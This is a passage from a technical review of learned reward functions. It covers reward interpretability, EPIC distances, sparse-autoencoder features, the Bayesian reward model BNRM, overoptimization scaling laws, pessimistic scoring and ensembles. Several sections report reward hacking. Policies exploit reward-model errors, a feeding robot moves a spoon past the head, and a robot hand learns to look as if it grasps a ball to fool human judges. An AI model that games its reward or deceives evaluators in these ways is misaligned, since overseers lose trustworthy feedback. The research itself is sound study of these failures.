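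In one task, an agent moves around a small grid and earns 1 for covering a goal block, which starts in one of two corners. Calculating this reward requires the image before the move, which shows the goal, and the image after it, which shows the agent on top. But the saliency map showed that the network used almost only the later image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise. When they tested this by deleting the goal from the image, the network gave a reward close to 1. It gave about 0 when the agent reached one of two goals, and a negative reward when there were many goals.

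Despite this apparent fault, policies trained on the network's reward in a grid with two goals did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The network's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. But if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, an agent trained on the same reward would go straight to it.

The Atari results also show how poorly saliency predicts behaviour. In Breakout the reward network relied on the ball, but in Seaquest it relied on the score display, which changes as soon as the player scores. Removing the display left the Breakout rewards unchanged and made the Seaquest rewards much noisier. Even though the rewards were noisier, a policy trained on the learned Seaquest reward without the display scored 540, or 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward achieved, compared with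 41% with the display. In Breakout the figure fell from 39% to 35% when the display was removed.

Michaud and colleagues conclude that these tools find many changes that do not affect the policy, because they treat every change in output as equally important. They also warn that a clean saliency map can give false security, since it does not guarantee a sound reward. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) similarly recommends, for policies, using a saliency map to form a hypothesis and then intervening on the environment to test it.

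### Removing the shaping before looking

In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) use potential shaping to make a learned reward as easy to read as possible. The potential is a table or a small neural network, trained by gradient descent to minimise a loss such as the average of |r| or log(1 + |r|) over transitions. Another loss favours rewards that change smoothly over time. Shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, and the method works with any network because it only needs to evaluate the original reward.

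AVRIL's squared penalty favours many small rewards over one large one, but the absolute-value and logarithmic penalties do not. The absolute-value penalty is the same for a single reward of 2 as for two rewards of 1, while the logarithmic penalty is lower for the single reward (1.10 against 1.39). The logarithmic penalty therefore tends to concentrate reward at a few transitions, which makes it easier for a person to find.

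Jenner and Gleave disguised simple rewards on 10 × 10 grids with several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and their simplification method recovered something close to the originals. Rewards learned from simulated comparisons still looked very noisy after simplification, and those learned from demonstrations by adversarial IRL were even further from the truth. In a task where a car must climb a hill, simplifying the learned rewards made them clearly easier to read, but some noise remained. Because the method removed all the noise from shaped versions of the true reward, Jenner and Gleave infer that the remaining noise is probably real error in the learned reward.

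A decision tree is another readable form. In the two-drug example, a tree that splits on drug A and then on drug B has four leaves and represents the reward exactly. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) lists several methods that learn trees, and one that trains a tree to imitate a reward network, but notes that such forms can hurt performance. An imitation also may not match the network exactly, and Michaud and colleagues object that the network may have faults that the simpler copy does not reproduce.

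### Distances between rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the EPIC distance, which compares two rewards without training a policy. It first converts each reward R to a standard form,

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[ γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S') ],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping subtracts Φ(s) from R(s,a,s'), it also subtracts Φ(s) from R(s,A,S'), which the formula subtracts in turn, so the two changes cancel. The terms in Φ(s') cancel in the same way, and the last term removes the constants. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The distances of 0.651 and 0.481 that Baur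 and colleagues measured in their cliff grid correspond to correlations of 0.15 and 0.54, so even their better reward was far from the true one.

EPIC also limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. The loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K grows when the chosen transitions cover the policies' behaviour poorly. This bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, K = 1, rewards of size 1 and a distance of 0.1, the loss could be up to 16, when the largest possible difference between two discounted totals is 20. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is "sound", meaning that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. A reward can have large values that barely distinguish one policy from another. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition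 Sparsity* (2025) adds that the exact standard form requires all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments, so larger ones need estimates.

A distance measures how much two reward functions differ, but does not show what either one rewards. Computing it also requires a second reward function, and outside benchmarks the true one is unknown.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

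In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a complete search instead of selected queries to examine reward models that score text. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary contains about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

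Two models from the same developer gave quite different rankings. The one built on Google's Gemma put variants of "love" near the top, and the one built on Meta's Llama put "freedom" first. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while many of the Llama model's lowest scores went to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, perhaps because such words often appear in rejected answers in the training data.

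Christian and colleagues then compared reward models' rankings of more than 7,000 items with rankings from a website where people vote on which of two things they rank higher. On average, two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way (a rank correlation of 0.55), while a reward model and the human voters agreed on about 65%. People ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked them about 6,600th on average. More common words also tended to get higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were, though not in every model.

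In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" to the language models the reward models were built on. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with individual achievement or with relationships. Llama-based reward models favoured the achievement words, while Gemma-based ones favoured the relationship words, even after identical training on the same preferences. The language models showed the same tendencies before any reward training.

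The starting model thus acts like an unstated prior. Ensemble members that all start from Llama would probably share its tendency, so disagreement among them would not reveal it. The search is also complete only for single-token answers. The larger vocabulary allows 65 billion two-token answers, and a reward model normally scores whole paragraphs.

### Naming the features inside a reward model

Other researchers look at a reward model's internal activations. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct the activations accurately by combining a few features chosen from a much larger set. They hope that each feature will then correspond to one concept.

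In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the reward directly from such features. They cut a language model off at its middle layer, attach an autoencoder, and make the reward a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features. Their larger model has about 65,000 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. GPT-4o described each feature after reading texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. Changing a feature's weight affects only the answers that activate that feature. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of safety features, the scores of the targeted texts shifted and other scores changed little.

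This makes the weights readable again, but the feature names are another model's guesses. Zhang and colleagues also freeze the autoencoder while they continue to train the layers below it, so the activations it receives can drift from those it learned its features on.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) leave the reward model intact and fit an autoencoder to its activations. They look for features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, then have GPT-4o rate each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. On 500 random features, human raters gave the same score as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than 2 points. This agreement supports the ratings but does not show how a feature affects the reward. For example, GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that promotes harm, yet its published score of +0.59 means it is more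 active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it responds to the subject of harm, which a good refusal also mentions.

Comparing high-reward and low-reward examples can pick out the wrong property. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares a language model's features on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning. The high-reward pieces were also longer, so a feature that seems to detect good reasoning may only detect length or a finished solution.

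### A Bayesian reward model with non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, combine named features with variational inference. Their model, BNRM, scores an answer as

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … ,

with 1,024 factors. θₖ is the strength of factor k in this answer, and Φₖ is the weight of that factor for all answers. Neither can be negative, so a large positive contribution can never hide a large negative one. Both have Gamma priors whose density is highest at zero, which favours explanations that use few factors.

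Scoring and training work as follows:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of activations.
2. A small network turns these into a shape k and a scale λ for each factor.
3. The program draws each strength from a Weibull distribution, using θ = λ(−log(1 − u))^(1/k) with u uniform between 0 and 1. This formula has simple derivatives, so gradients can pass through the random draw. A scale of zero switches the factor off.
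4. It draws the weights Φ from Weibull distributions of their own and computes the reward.
5. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of the human's choice between two answers, and training updates all the networks together.

Step 2 is amortised inference, as in AVRIL, but learning from comparisons requires no Q-network.

The objective is the expected log-likelihood minus η times the two KL divergences from the priors, with η = 0.00001. With 40,000 comparisons, an exact ELBO averaged over the data would give the divergence for Φ a weight of 1/40,000, or 0.000025, which is close to η. But it would give the average divergence for θ a weight of 1, so with η this small, the prior hardly constrains θ. Duan and colleagues treat the spread of θ as disagreement in human preferences and the spread of Φ as the model's own uncertainty, but they do not test whether either spread is the right size.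 The distribution also leaves out uncertainty about the underlying language model.

### Does BNRM resist reward hacking?

The table shows accuracy in predicting human preferences after training on 40,000 comparisons, for two small Gemma models. RewardBench is a standard test set that differs from the training data. InfoRM is a rival method designed to filter irrelevant information out of the activations.

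| Method | Gemma 2B: held-out data | RewardBench | Gemma 2 2B: held-out data | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 64.5 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 65.2 | 75.1 | 77.8 |
| InfoRM | 71.6 | 71.2 | 73.9 | 79.2 |
| BNRM | 74.2 | 72.5 | 77.2 | 79.7 |

BNRM also held up better when Duan and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels. With 400,000 comparisons, InfoRM overtook BNRM on RewardBench for the second model, 80.7 to 79.5. BNRM raised the RewardBench score of a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model only from 93.1 to 93.6.

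Reward models often give long answers higher scores, which a policy can exploit. On a test set where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward is 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for BNRM. But BNRM still scores the worse answer higher in most pairs. Its accuracy is about 36%, compared with about 34% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

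In another test, a language model wrote up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. A larger "gold" reward model then scored the picks. On Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary model's picks fell behind as the number of answers grew, while BNRM's stayed in line with the gold scores. But the gold model was trained on the same collection of preferences, so it could share some of BNRM's errors.

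Duan and colleagues also trained two language models with BNRM as the reward and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report that the average score rose from 62.83 to 74.98 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 55.68 to 62.25 for the other model. The starting averages do not match the individual scores in the same table, which average 67.5 and 62.1. The gains are therefore about 7.5 and 0.2 points instead of 12.2 and 6.6. Two reading and trivia benchmarks account for nearly all of the first gain, and the other six improved by 0.6 points on average. For the second model, four of the five rival methods have higher averages than BNRM when the averages are computed from the individual scores.

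Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained Llama model and the original. They preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%, with the rest tied. This is evidence that training on BNRM's reward improved the answers, but not that BNRM prevented reward hacking, because the comparison did not include a model trained on an ordinary reward.

### How readable the factors are

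GPT-5 named each factor by reading the answers that activate it most. The most heavily weighted factors include "step-by-step instructional writing" and "terse one-liners & refusals". These names describe an answer's form more than its quality, although Duan and colleagues present the factors as preferences about meaning.

Factor 343 raises the reward, although its name suggests that it lowers it. GPT-5 labelled it "Safety Misfire / Low-Quality Reply", and its strongest example is a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. The factor's strength there is 0.97 and its weight is 0.0302, so it adds about 0.03 to the reward. No factor in BNRM can lower the reward, so a bad answer can lose only by activating other factors less. GPT-5's instructions nevertheless listed "Penalty" as a possible role for a factor.

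Duan and colleagues repeated the training with other random seeds, another model and another data set, and report that seven families of factors reappeared every time. But their table has gaps. For example, it shows no factor for mathematical problem-solving in two of the four repeats. Some factors also belong to several families. In one run, factor 823 stands for both refusing unsafe requests and complying with them.

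According to one argument from the theory of non-negative factorisation, the factors are unique apart from their order and scale. Human comparisons alone cannot guarantee this, because they depend only on the total reward. A network that put the entire reward into one factor and left the others at zero would predict the same choices. Only the priors and the training process favour one way of dividing the reward over another, and the prior on θ has very little weight.

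BNRM is easier to inspect than an ordinary reward model because one can list exactly what each factor contributes to a score, although the names given to the factors are inexact. The method fits a distribution for each factor, but the published examples give only a single weight.

### Explaining the posterior as well as its mean

The posterior mean can hide what all the plausible rewards have in common. Suppose half the rewards in a posterior rise by 1 for each unit of some measurement and the other half fall by 1. Their mean does not depend on the measurement, so a saliency map of the mean would not highlight the measurement, even though every one of these rewards depends on it.

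In the blood-pressure example, suppose both weights have a posterior mean of 0.5. Their sum is positive in practically all posterior samples, but w₁ is positive in only 80% of them and both weights are positive in only 61%. It would therefore be more useful to report the result for the sum and describe the split between the two measurements as unknown than to conclude from the equal means that both matter equally. The mean-field fit would hide this uncertainty by making w₁ positive in 99% of samples.

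The same approach works for a neural reward:

1. Draw complete reward functions from the posterior. An ensemble, a distribution over network weights or QVIRL's correlated action values can supply them. AVRIL's independent Gaussians cannot, because they leave out the correlations between states.
2. Put the samples in a comparable form by removing the shaping and fixing the scale.
3. Apply the same explanation to each sample, and report how often the conclusion holds. For the ventilator, this could be the share of samples in which the advantage of ventilating grows as oxygen falls.
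4. Group the samples by their EPIC distance, then explain one reward from each group and give the group's share of the samples.

Gleave and colleagues suggest the grouping in step 4 for reward models trained with different methods or data. Their bound on the loss gives some guarantee for the other rewards in a group, and they expect larger groups to be more likely correct because several methods reached the same answer. This second argument does not apply to samples from one posterior, which all share a prior and a model of the expert. The size of a group of such samples reflects only the probability that the posterior assigns to it. If the posterior is too narrow, as AVRIL's was on the random grids, the samples and their explanations will agree more than the data justify.

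## Optimising a policy against an uncertain black-box reward

A learned reward is usually used to train a policy, and training searches for behaviour that scores high. Behaviour can score high because it is good or because the reward network overestimates it. Training favours both equally, so the policy learns overestimated behaviour along with real improvements.

A small calculation shows how easily a reward network's errors can determine which answer scores highest. A language model writes 1,000 answers to a prompt, and their true rewards have a standard normal distribution. For the 990 answers that resemble the network's training data, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten are unlike anything in that data, and their errors have a standard deviation of 5. The highest score among the familiar answers averages 3.6, and the answer that gets it has an average true reward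 of 2.9. The highest score among the unfamiliar answers averages 7.8, but the answer that gets it has an average true reward of only 0.3. An unfamiliar answer gets the top score overall more than nine times in ten. A test set that resembles the training data would not reveal the problem, because it would contain no such answers.

The exact posterior mean avoids this problem. With a standard normal prior, it divides each score by 1 plus the error variance, which multiplies familiar scores by 0.80 and unfamiliar ones by 0.04. The score of 7.8 shrinks to 0.3, so the search picks a familiar answer. An ordinary network extrapolates far from the data instead of shrinking its output in this way.

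### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this failure in simulated robots. They call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has a low test error but produces a poor policy. They trained networks on 52,326 comparisons labelled using the true reward, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

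| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score (277 against 124 for feeding). The training algorithm had successfully optimised the learned reward, and the poor performance came from errors in that reward.

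In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face. The network learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. The two distances are equal in front of the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon past the head. In the reaching task, joint speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward. The network gave speed a small positive weight, and the policy folded the arm and spun it far faster than in any training example.

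Higher validation accuracy did not reliably produce better policies, as some networks with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than networks with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true reward. Rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data than rewards learned from clean labels, but they were further from it on the states that the trained policies visited. Adding a penalty for leaving the training data made the policies even worse, because a network had to estimate the penalty and the policies exploited that network too.

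### How far to optimise

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimised answers against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

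Let d be the square root of the KL divergence of the optimised policy from the initial one. The gold score followed the curves

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their curves fell more slowly.

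Noise with a fixed variance can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus normally distributed noise of this kind, selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the true reward, but by less than it raises the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers outside the proxy's training data, where the relation between the two scores no longer holds.

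A common safeguard is to penalise the KL divergence from the initial policy during training. In these experiments the penalty worked like early stopping, because the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger, because a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot, and a large change may be unrelated to the reward.

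How far one can safely go depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive two limits from a simple model in which true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. A policy within a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected best of the relevant ones, which is at most

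σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

For p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the limit is 3.9σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.6 cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.45σ.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. When label noise reversed about a third of the preferences, the fit still explained about 95% of the variation.

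The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The experiments don't show where to stop in a particular case, because Aouad and colleagues located each peak with the gold model, which a real user does not have. They also selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy.

### Turning a posterior into a score

Training needs one score for each answer, and the simplest choice is the posterior mean. A lower confidence bound subtracts some multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% is the average reward over the worst 10% of the posterior.

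Language-model training usually maximises

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy and π_ref is the model before this training. Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, not the reliability of an expert. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Let β = 1, and let π_ref give answers A and B with equal probability. The reward posteriors are both normal, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for A, and a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for B.

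| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.50 | 62% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.80 | −0.50 | 21% |
| CVaR at 10% | 0.65 | −2.01 | 7% |
| Optimistic: mean plus variance/2β | 1.02 | 3.50 | 92% |
| Pessimistic: mean minus variance/2β | 0.98 | −0.50 | 19% |

The posterior is the same in every row, yet B ends up anywhere from rare to almost certain.

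For a plan with several steps, the rule should apply to the total reward, because the total's uncertainty depends on how the individual rewards are correlated. In the earlier example of ten correlated rewards, subtracting one standard deviation from each lowers the total by 10, but the total's standard deviation is only 7.4. It also helps to measure rewards relative to a fixed baseline, such as the current policy. Otherwise the "worst cases" may just be those where the rewards' shared level is low.

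### Why a Bayesian derivation can favour uncertainty

The optimistic and pessimistic rules come from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). For the optimistic rule, they introduce a yes-or-no variable O, which records whether an answer is "optimal", and assume

P(O = yes | r) = exp(r/β),

after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Conditioning on O = yes, with π_ref as the prior over answers, gives the usual trained policy when r is known. When r is uncertain, Bayes' theorem averages exp(r/β) over the posterior. The exponential curves upwards, so a chance of a very high reward adds more to this average than an equal chance of a very low one takes away. Converting the average back to a reward gives

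β log E[exp(r/β)],

which for a normal posterior is the mean plus variance/2β.

Averaging the training objective over the posterior gives no bonus for uncertainty, because the reward enters the objective linearly and only its mean remains. The bonus appears because the derivation treats exp(r/β) as a probability and averages it before taking the logarithm. QVIRL's loss similarly differs from the ELBO in the order of the average and the logarithm. Rewards under a normal posterior also have no upper bound, so exp(r/β) can exceed 1, and Hahami and colleagues call the probability interpretation informal in that case.

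For the pessimistic rule, they imagine an adversary who may replace the posterior p with another distribution Q but pays β KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The score is the lowest total of expected reward and payment that the adversary can achieve:

−β log E[exp(−r/β)].

With a normal posterior, the adversary lowers the mean by variance/β and incurs a penalty of half that amount. In the example, B's mean falls by 4, from 1.5 to −2.5, and adding the penalty of 2 gives a score of −0.5.

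The minus sign thus follows from assuming that something is working against the user. Policy search can have that effect when the posterior is wrong, because it favours answers whose rewards the posterior overestimates. If the posterior is exact, there is nothing to exploit. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in their proof, where the proxy is the exact posterior mean. Every policy's true reward then equals, on average, the reward the proxy predicts, and optimising harder cannot reduce it. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, which makes sense as a correction for a poor posterior or when a very bad outcome matters more than an equally large gain.

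The formula also connects several existing rules. As β grows, the adversary has less effect and the score approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the score for an ensemble approaches that of its lowest-scoring member. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is exact for a normal posterior, with the multiple set at 1/(2β). This value assumes that the adversary's β equals the weight of the KL penalty, though the paper notes that the two need not be equal.

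The paper contains no experiments, only an illustration with ten ensemble members, eight of which give a suspicious answer a high reward. Suppose those eight score the answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the estimated variance is 1.6. At β = 1, the exact pessimistic score is 0.43, and the normal formula gives 0.60. At β = 0.2, the exact score is −0.68, but the normal formula gives −2.6, far below the lowest member's score of −1. Hahami and his co-authors still recommend the normal formula for small ensembles, because a few members are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution reliably.

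### Cautious policies on random grids

Bajgar and colleagues tested cautious policies on the 100 random grids described earlier. For each method, they trained one policy to maximise the mean return under its posterior and another to maximise the CVaR at 10%. They scored every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's reference posterior. Returns are scaled as before, but scores under the reference posterior can exceed 100 because it includes rewards that allow higher returns.

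| Policy | True return | Average over the reference posterior | Average over its worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

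QVIRL's cautious policy raised return in the worst cases only from 49.0 to 49.7, a gain smaller than the standard errors of about 3 to 4 points. It lost 16.8 points of average return under the posterior and 3.9 points of true return. ValueWalk's cautious policy gained 2.2 points in the worst cases and lost 4.4 on average. Bajgar and his co-authors suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than its mean. This is plausible, since QVIRL's rewards are Gaussian and the sampled posteriors on a smaller grid were often skewed towards low values. QVIRL may therefore underestimate how bad the worst cases are, in which case its cautious policy would protect against the wrong ones.

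AVRIL has by far the worst posterior, and caution helped it most. The paper describes CVaR as improving the worst cases while lowering average return for all methods, but AVRIL's average rose too. Its mean policy was worse than random under the true reward, so almost any change could have improved it a lot. This fits the view that pessimism corrects for a bad posterior, although AVRIL's cautious policy still did far worse than QVIRL's ordinary one.

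The last row shows the drawback of caution. The policy that is best under the true reward looks risky under the posterior because it passes through states the expert never visited, where the reward could be negative. An agent that avoids those states acts sensibly given what it has seen, but it will miss the best routes.

### Do ensembles and Laplace approximations protect?

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the last two methods showed no over-optimisation, while using the mean led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the last two methods reduced over-optimisation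 but needed a small KL penalty to remove it completely.

The lowest score tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. A larger ensemble therefore makes the policy more cautious even if the extra members add no new information.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated reward uncertainty from a single model. They used LoRA, which freezes a network's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each one. After ordinary training, a Laplace approximation gives these corrections a Gaussian posterior with covariance Σ. If g is the gradient of an answer's reward with respect to the corrections, the reward has variance gᵀΣg. The researchers subtracted a multiple of either the variance or the standard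 deviation from the trained model's score.

Their proxy had only 70 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model provided the gold scores. In their example of unchecked optimisation, they asked a heavily optimised policy for a company that gives back to the community, and it produced a long chain of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy scored this answer 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9.

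In a test with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the single model's gold score eventually fell as n grew, and both penalties helped considerably. An ensemble also did much better than the single model, and applying the Laplace penalty to an ensemble did better still. Yang and colleagues also report a benefit in reinforcement learning. But the size of the penalty was a free parameter, and choosing it well requires an independent measure of quality.

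Their formula for the combined method also assumes that the members' errors are independent, which is the weak point of ensembles in general. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members sometimes make the same mistake. Ensembles whose members started from separately pretrained language models worked better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, but even their members shared some errors, which the policies exploited.

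If each ensemble member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of five members has an error variance of 0.84, and the average of a hundred has 0.80. The variance between members' scores is only 0.2, so a penalty based on their disagreement misses most of the error, and adding members would not help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a matching result for policies. As an ensemble grows, it leads to the right policy if its members are unbiased, but to the policy that is best for the biased reward if they share a bias.

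A Laplace approximation has a similar limitation because it covers only small changes to one trained network. Its variance leaves out the predictions of any quite different network that would explain the comparisons equally well.

These experiments show that penalties can help, but it is less clear that a better posterior gives better protection. *RewardUQ*, the comparison of uncertainty methods above, deliberately leaves out policy training. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, notes that most benchmarks test whether a model's uncertainty is accurate, not whether using it improves the outcome. It also warns that a system that acts on a poorly calibrated signal can amplify its errors.

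### Failures that a posterior can and cannot flag

The feeding robot's mistake should show up in a good posterior. Rewards based on the signed distance and on the absolute distance fit the training data about equally well but disagree strongly behind the patient's head, so a posterior that includes both will have a large spread there. The spinning arm is a similar case. Suppose the weight on joint speed has a posterior mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02. At a demonstrated speed of 5, speed adds 0.05 to the reward on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a speed of 200, it adds 2, with a standard deviation of 4. Optimising the mean reward therefore favours spinning, but the pessimistic rule with β = 1 turns the bonus of 2 into a penalty of 6.

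But the posterior has to be right about the answers that the optimised policy produces, and ordinary calibration tests do not measure this. If we give each score for the 1,000 answers at the start of this section a 90% interval based on an error of 0.5, the intervals contain the true reward for 89% of all the answers. For the ten unfamiliar answers, they contain it only 13% of the time, and the search nearly always picks one of those ten.

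New comparisons between the policy's own answers can correct such errors. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b d log k to the final gold score if a and b stay constant. Retraining a large reward model for each round takes a lot of compute. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a way to update with less, using a variational reward model that infers its posterior from a few examples in its input.

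The kind of uncertainty being penalised also matters. Zhang and colleagues describe a reward model that predicts an aleatoric variance for each answer, which is used as a penalty in training. This penalty steers the policy away from controversial answers, but it does not penalise a strange answer that the model wrongly predicts everyone will like.

Some reward errors do not show up as uncertainty in the posterior. In another version of the feeding task, the reward network received no information about the food. It learned to assign high reward to a spoon near the mouth, which was correct in the training data, and the policy brought the spoon there after spilling the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%. The training data included many examples of the spoon in that position, so even an exact posterior over rewards based on the observed features could have been confident. A policy trained on the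 true reward with the same limited inputs succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information harmed only the learned reward.

Errors in the labels are just as hard to detect. In an experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because the people judging it preferred what looked like a grasp. More comparisons from the same judges would narrow the posterior around that preference, and its spread would be smallest where the policy had learned to deceive them.

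## Applying reward posteriors to language models

When a language model writes, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transitions are known and deterministic. This makes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) easier with text than in a hospital. Researchers have used reward posteriors both to train language models on human data and to audit trained models by inferring what their training rewarded.

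### AVRIL's objective for text

Cai, Yuan and colleagues developed a training method called AVA (Approximated Variational Alignment) in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*. AVA adds two output heads to one transformer. The Q-value head gives an action value for every token in the vocabulary, and the reward head gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each token of the text. For demonstrations, the objective has the same three terms as AVRIL's, but the first becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

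AVA can start from a pretrained language model by treating its log-probabilities as action values. But log-probabilities determine action values only up to an unknown additive constant for each state, and this shortcut in effect sets those constants to zero. The implied reward of a token is then its own log-probability minus γ times that of the next token. With γ = 0.9, a token with probability 0.5 has an implied reward of 1.38 if the next token had probability 0.1, and −0.60 if the next token had probability 0.9. A token therefore gets a higher reward when a less probable token follows it. The reward head's standard deviation has to cover this variation, so it partly measures how predictable the text is rather than uncertainty about what people prefer.

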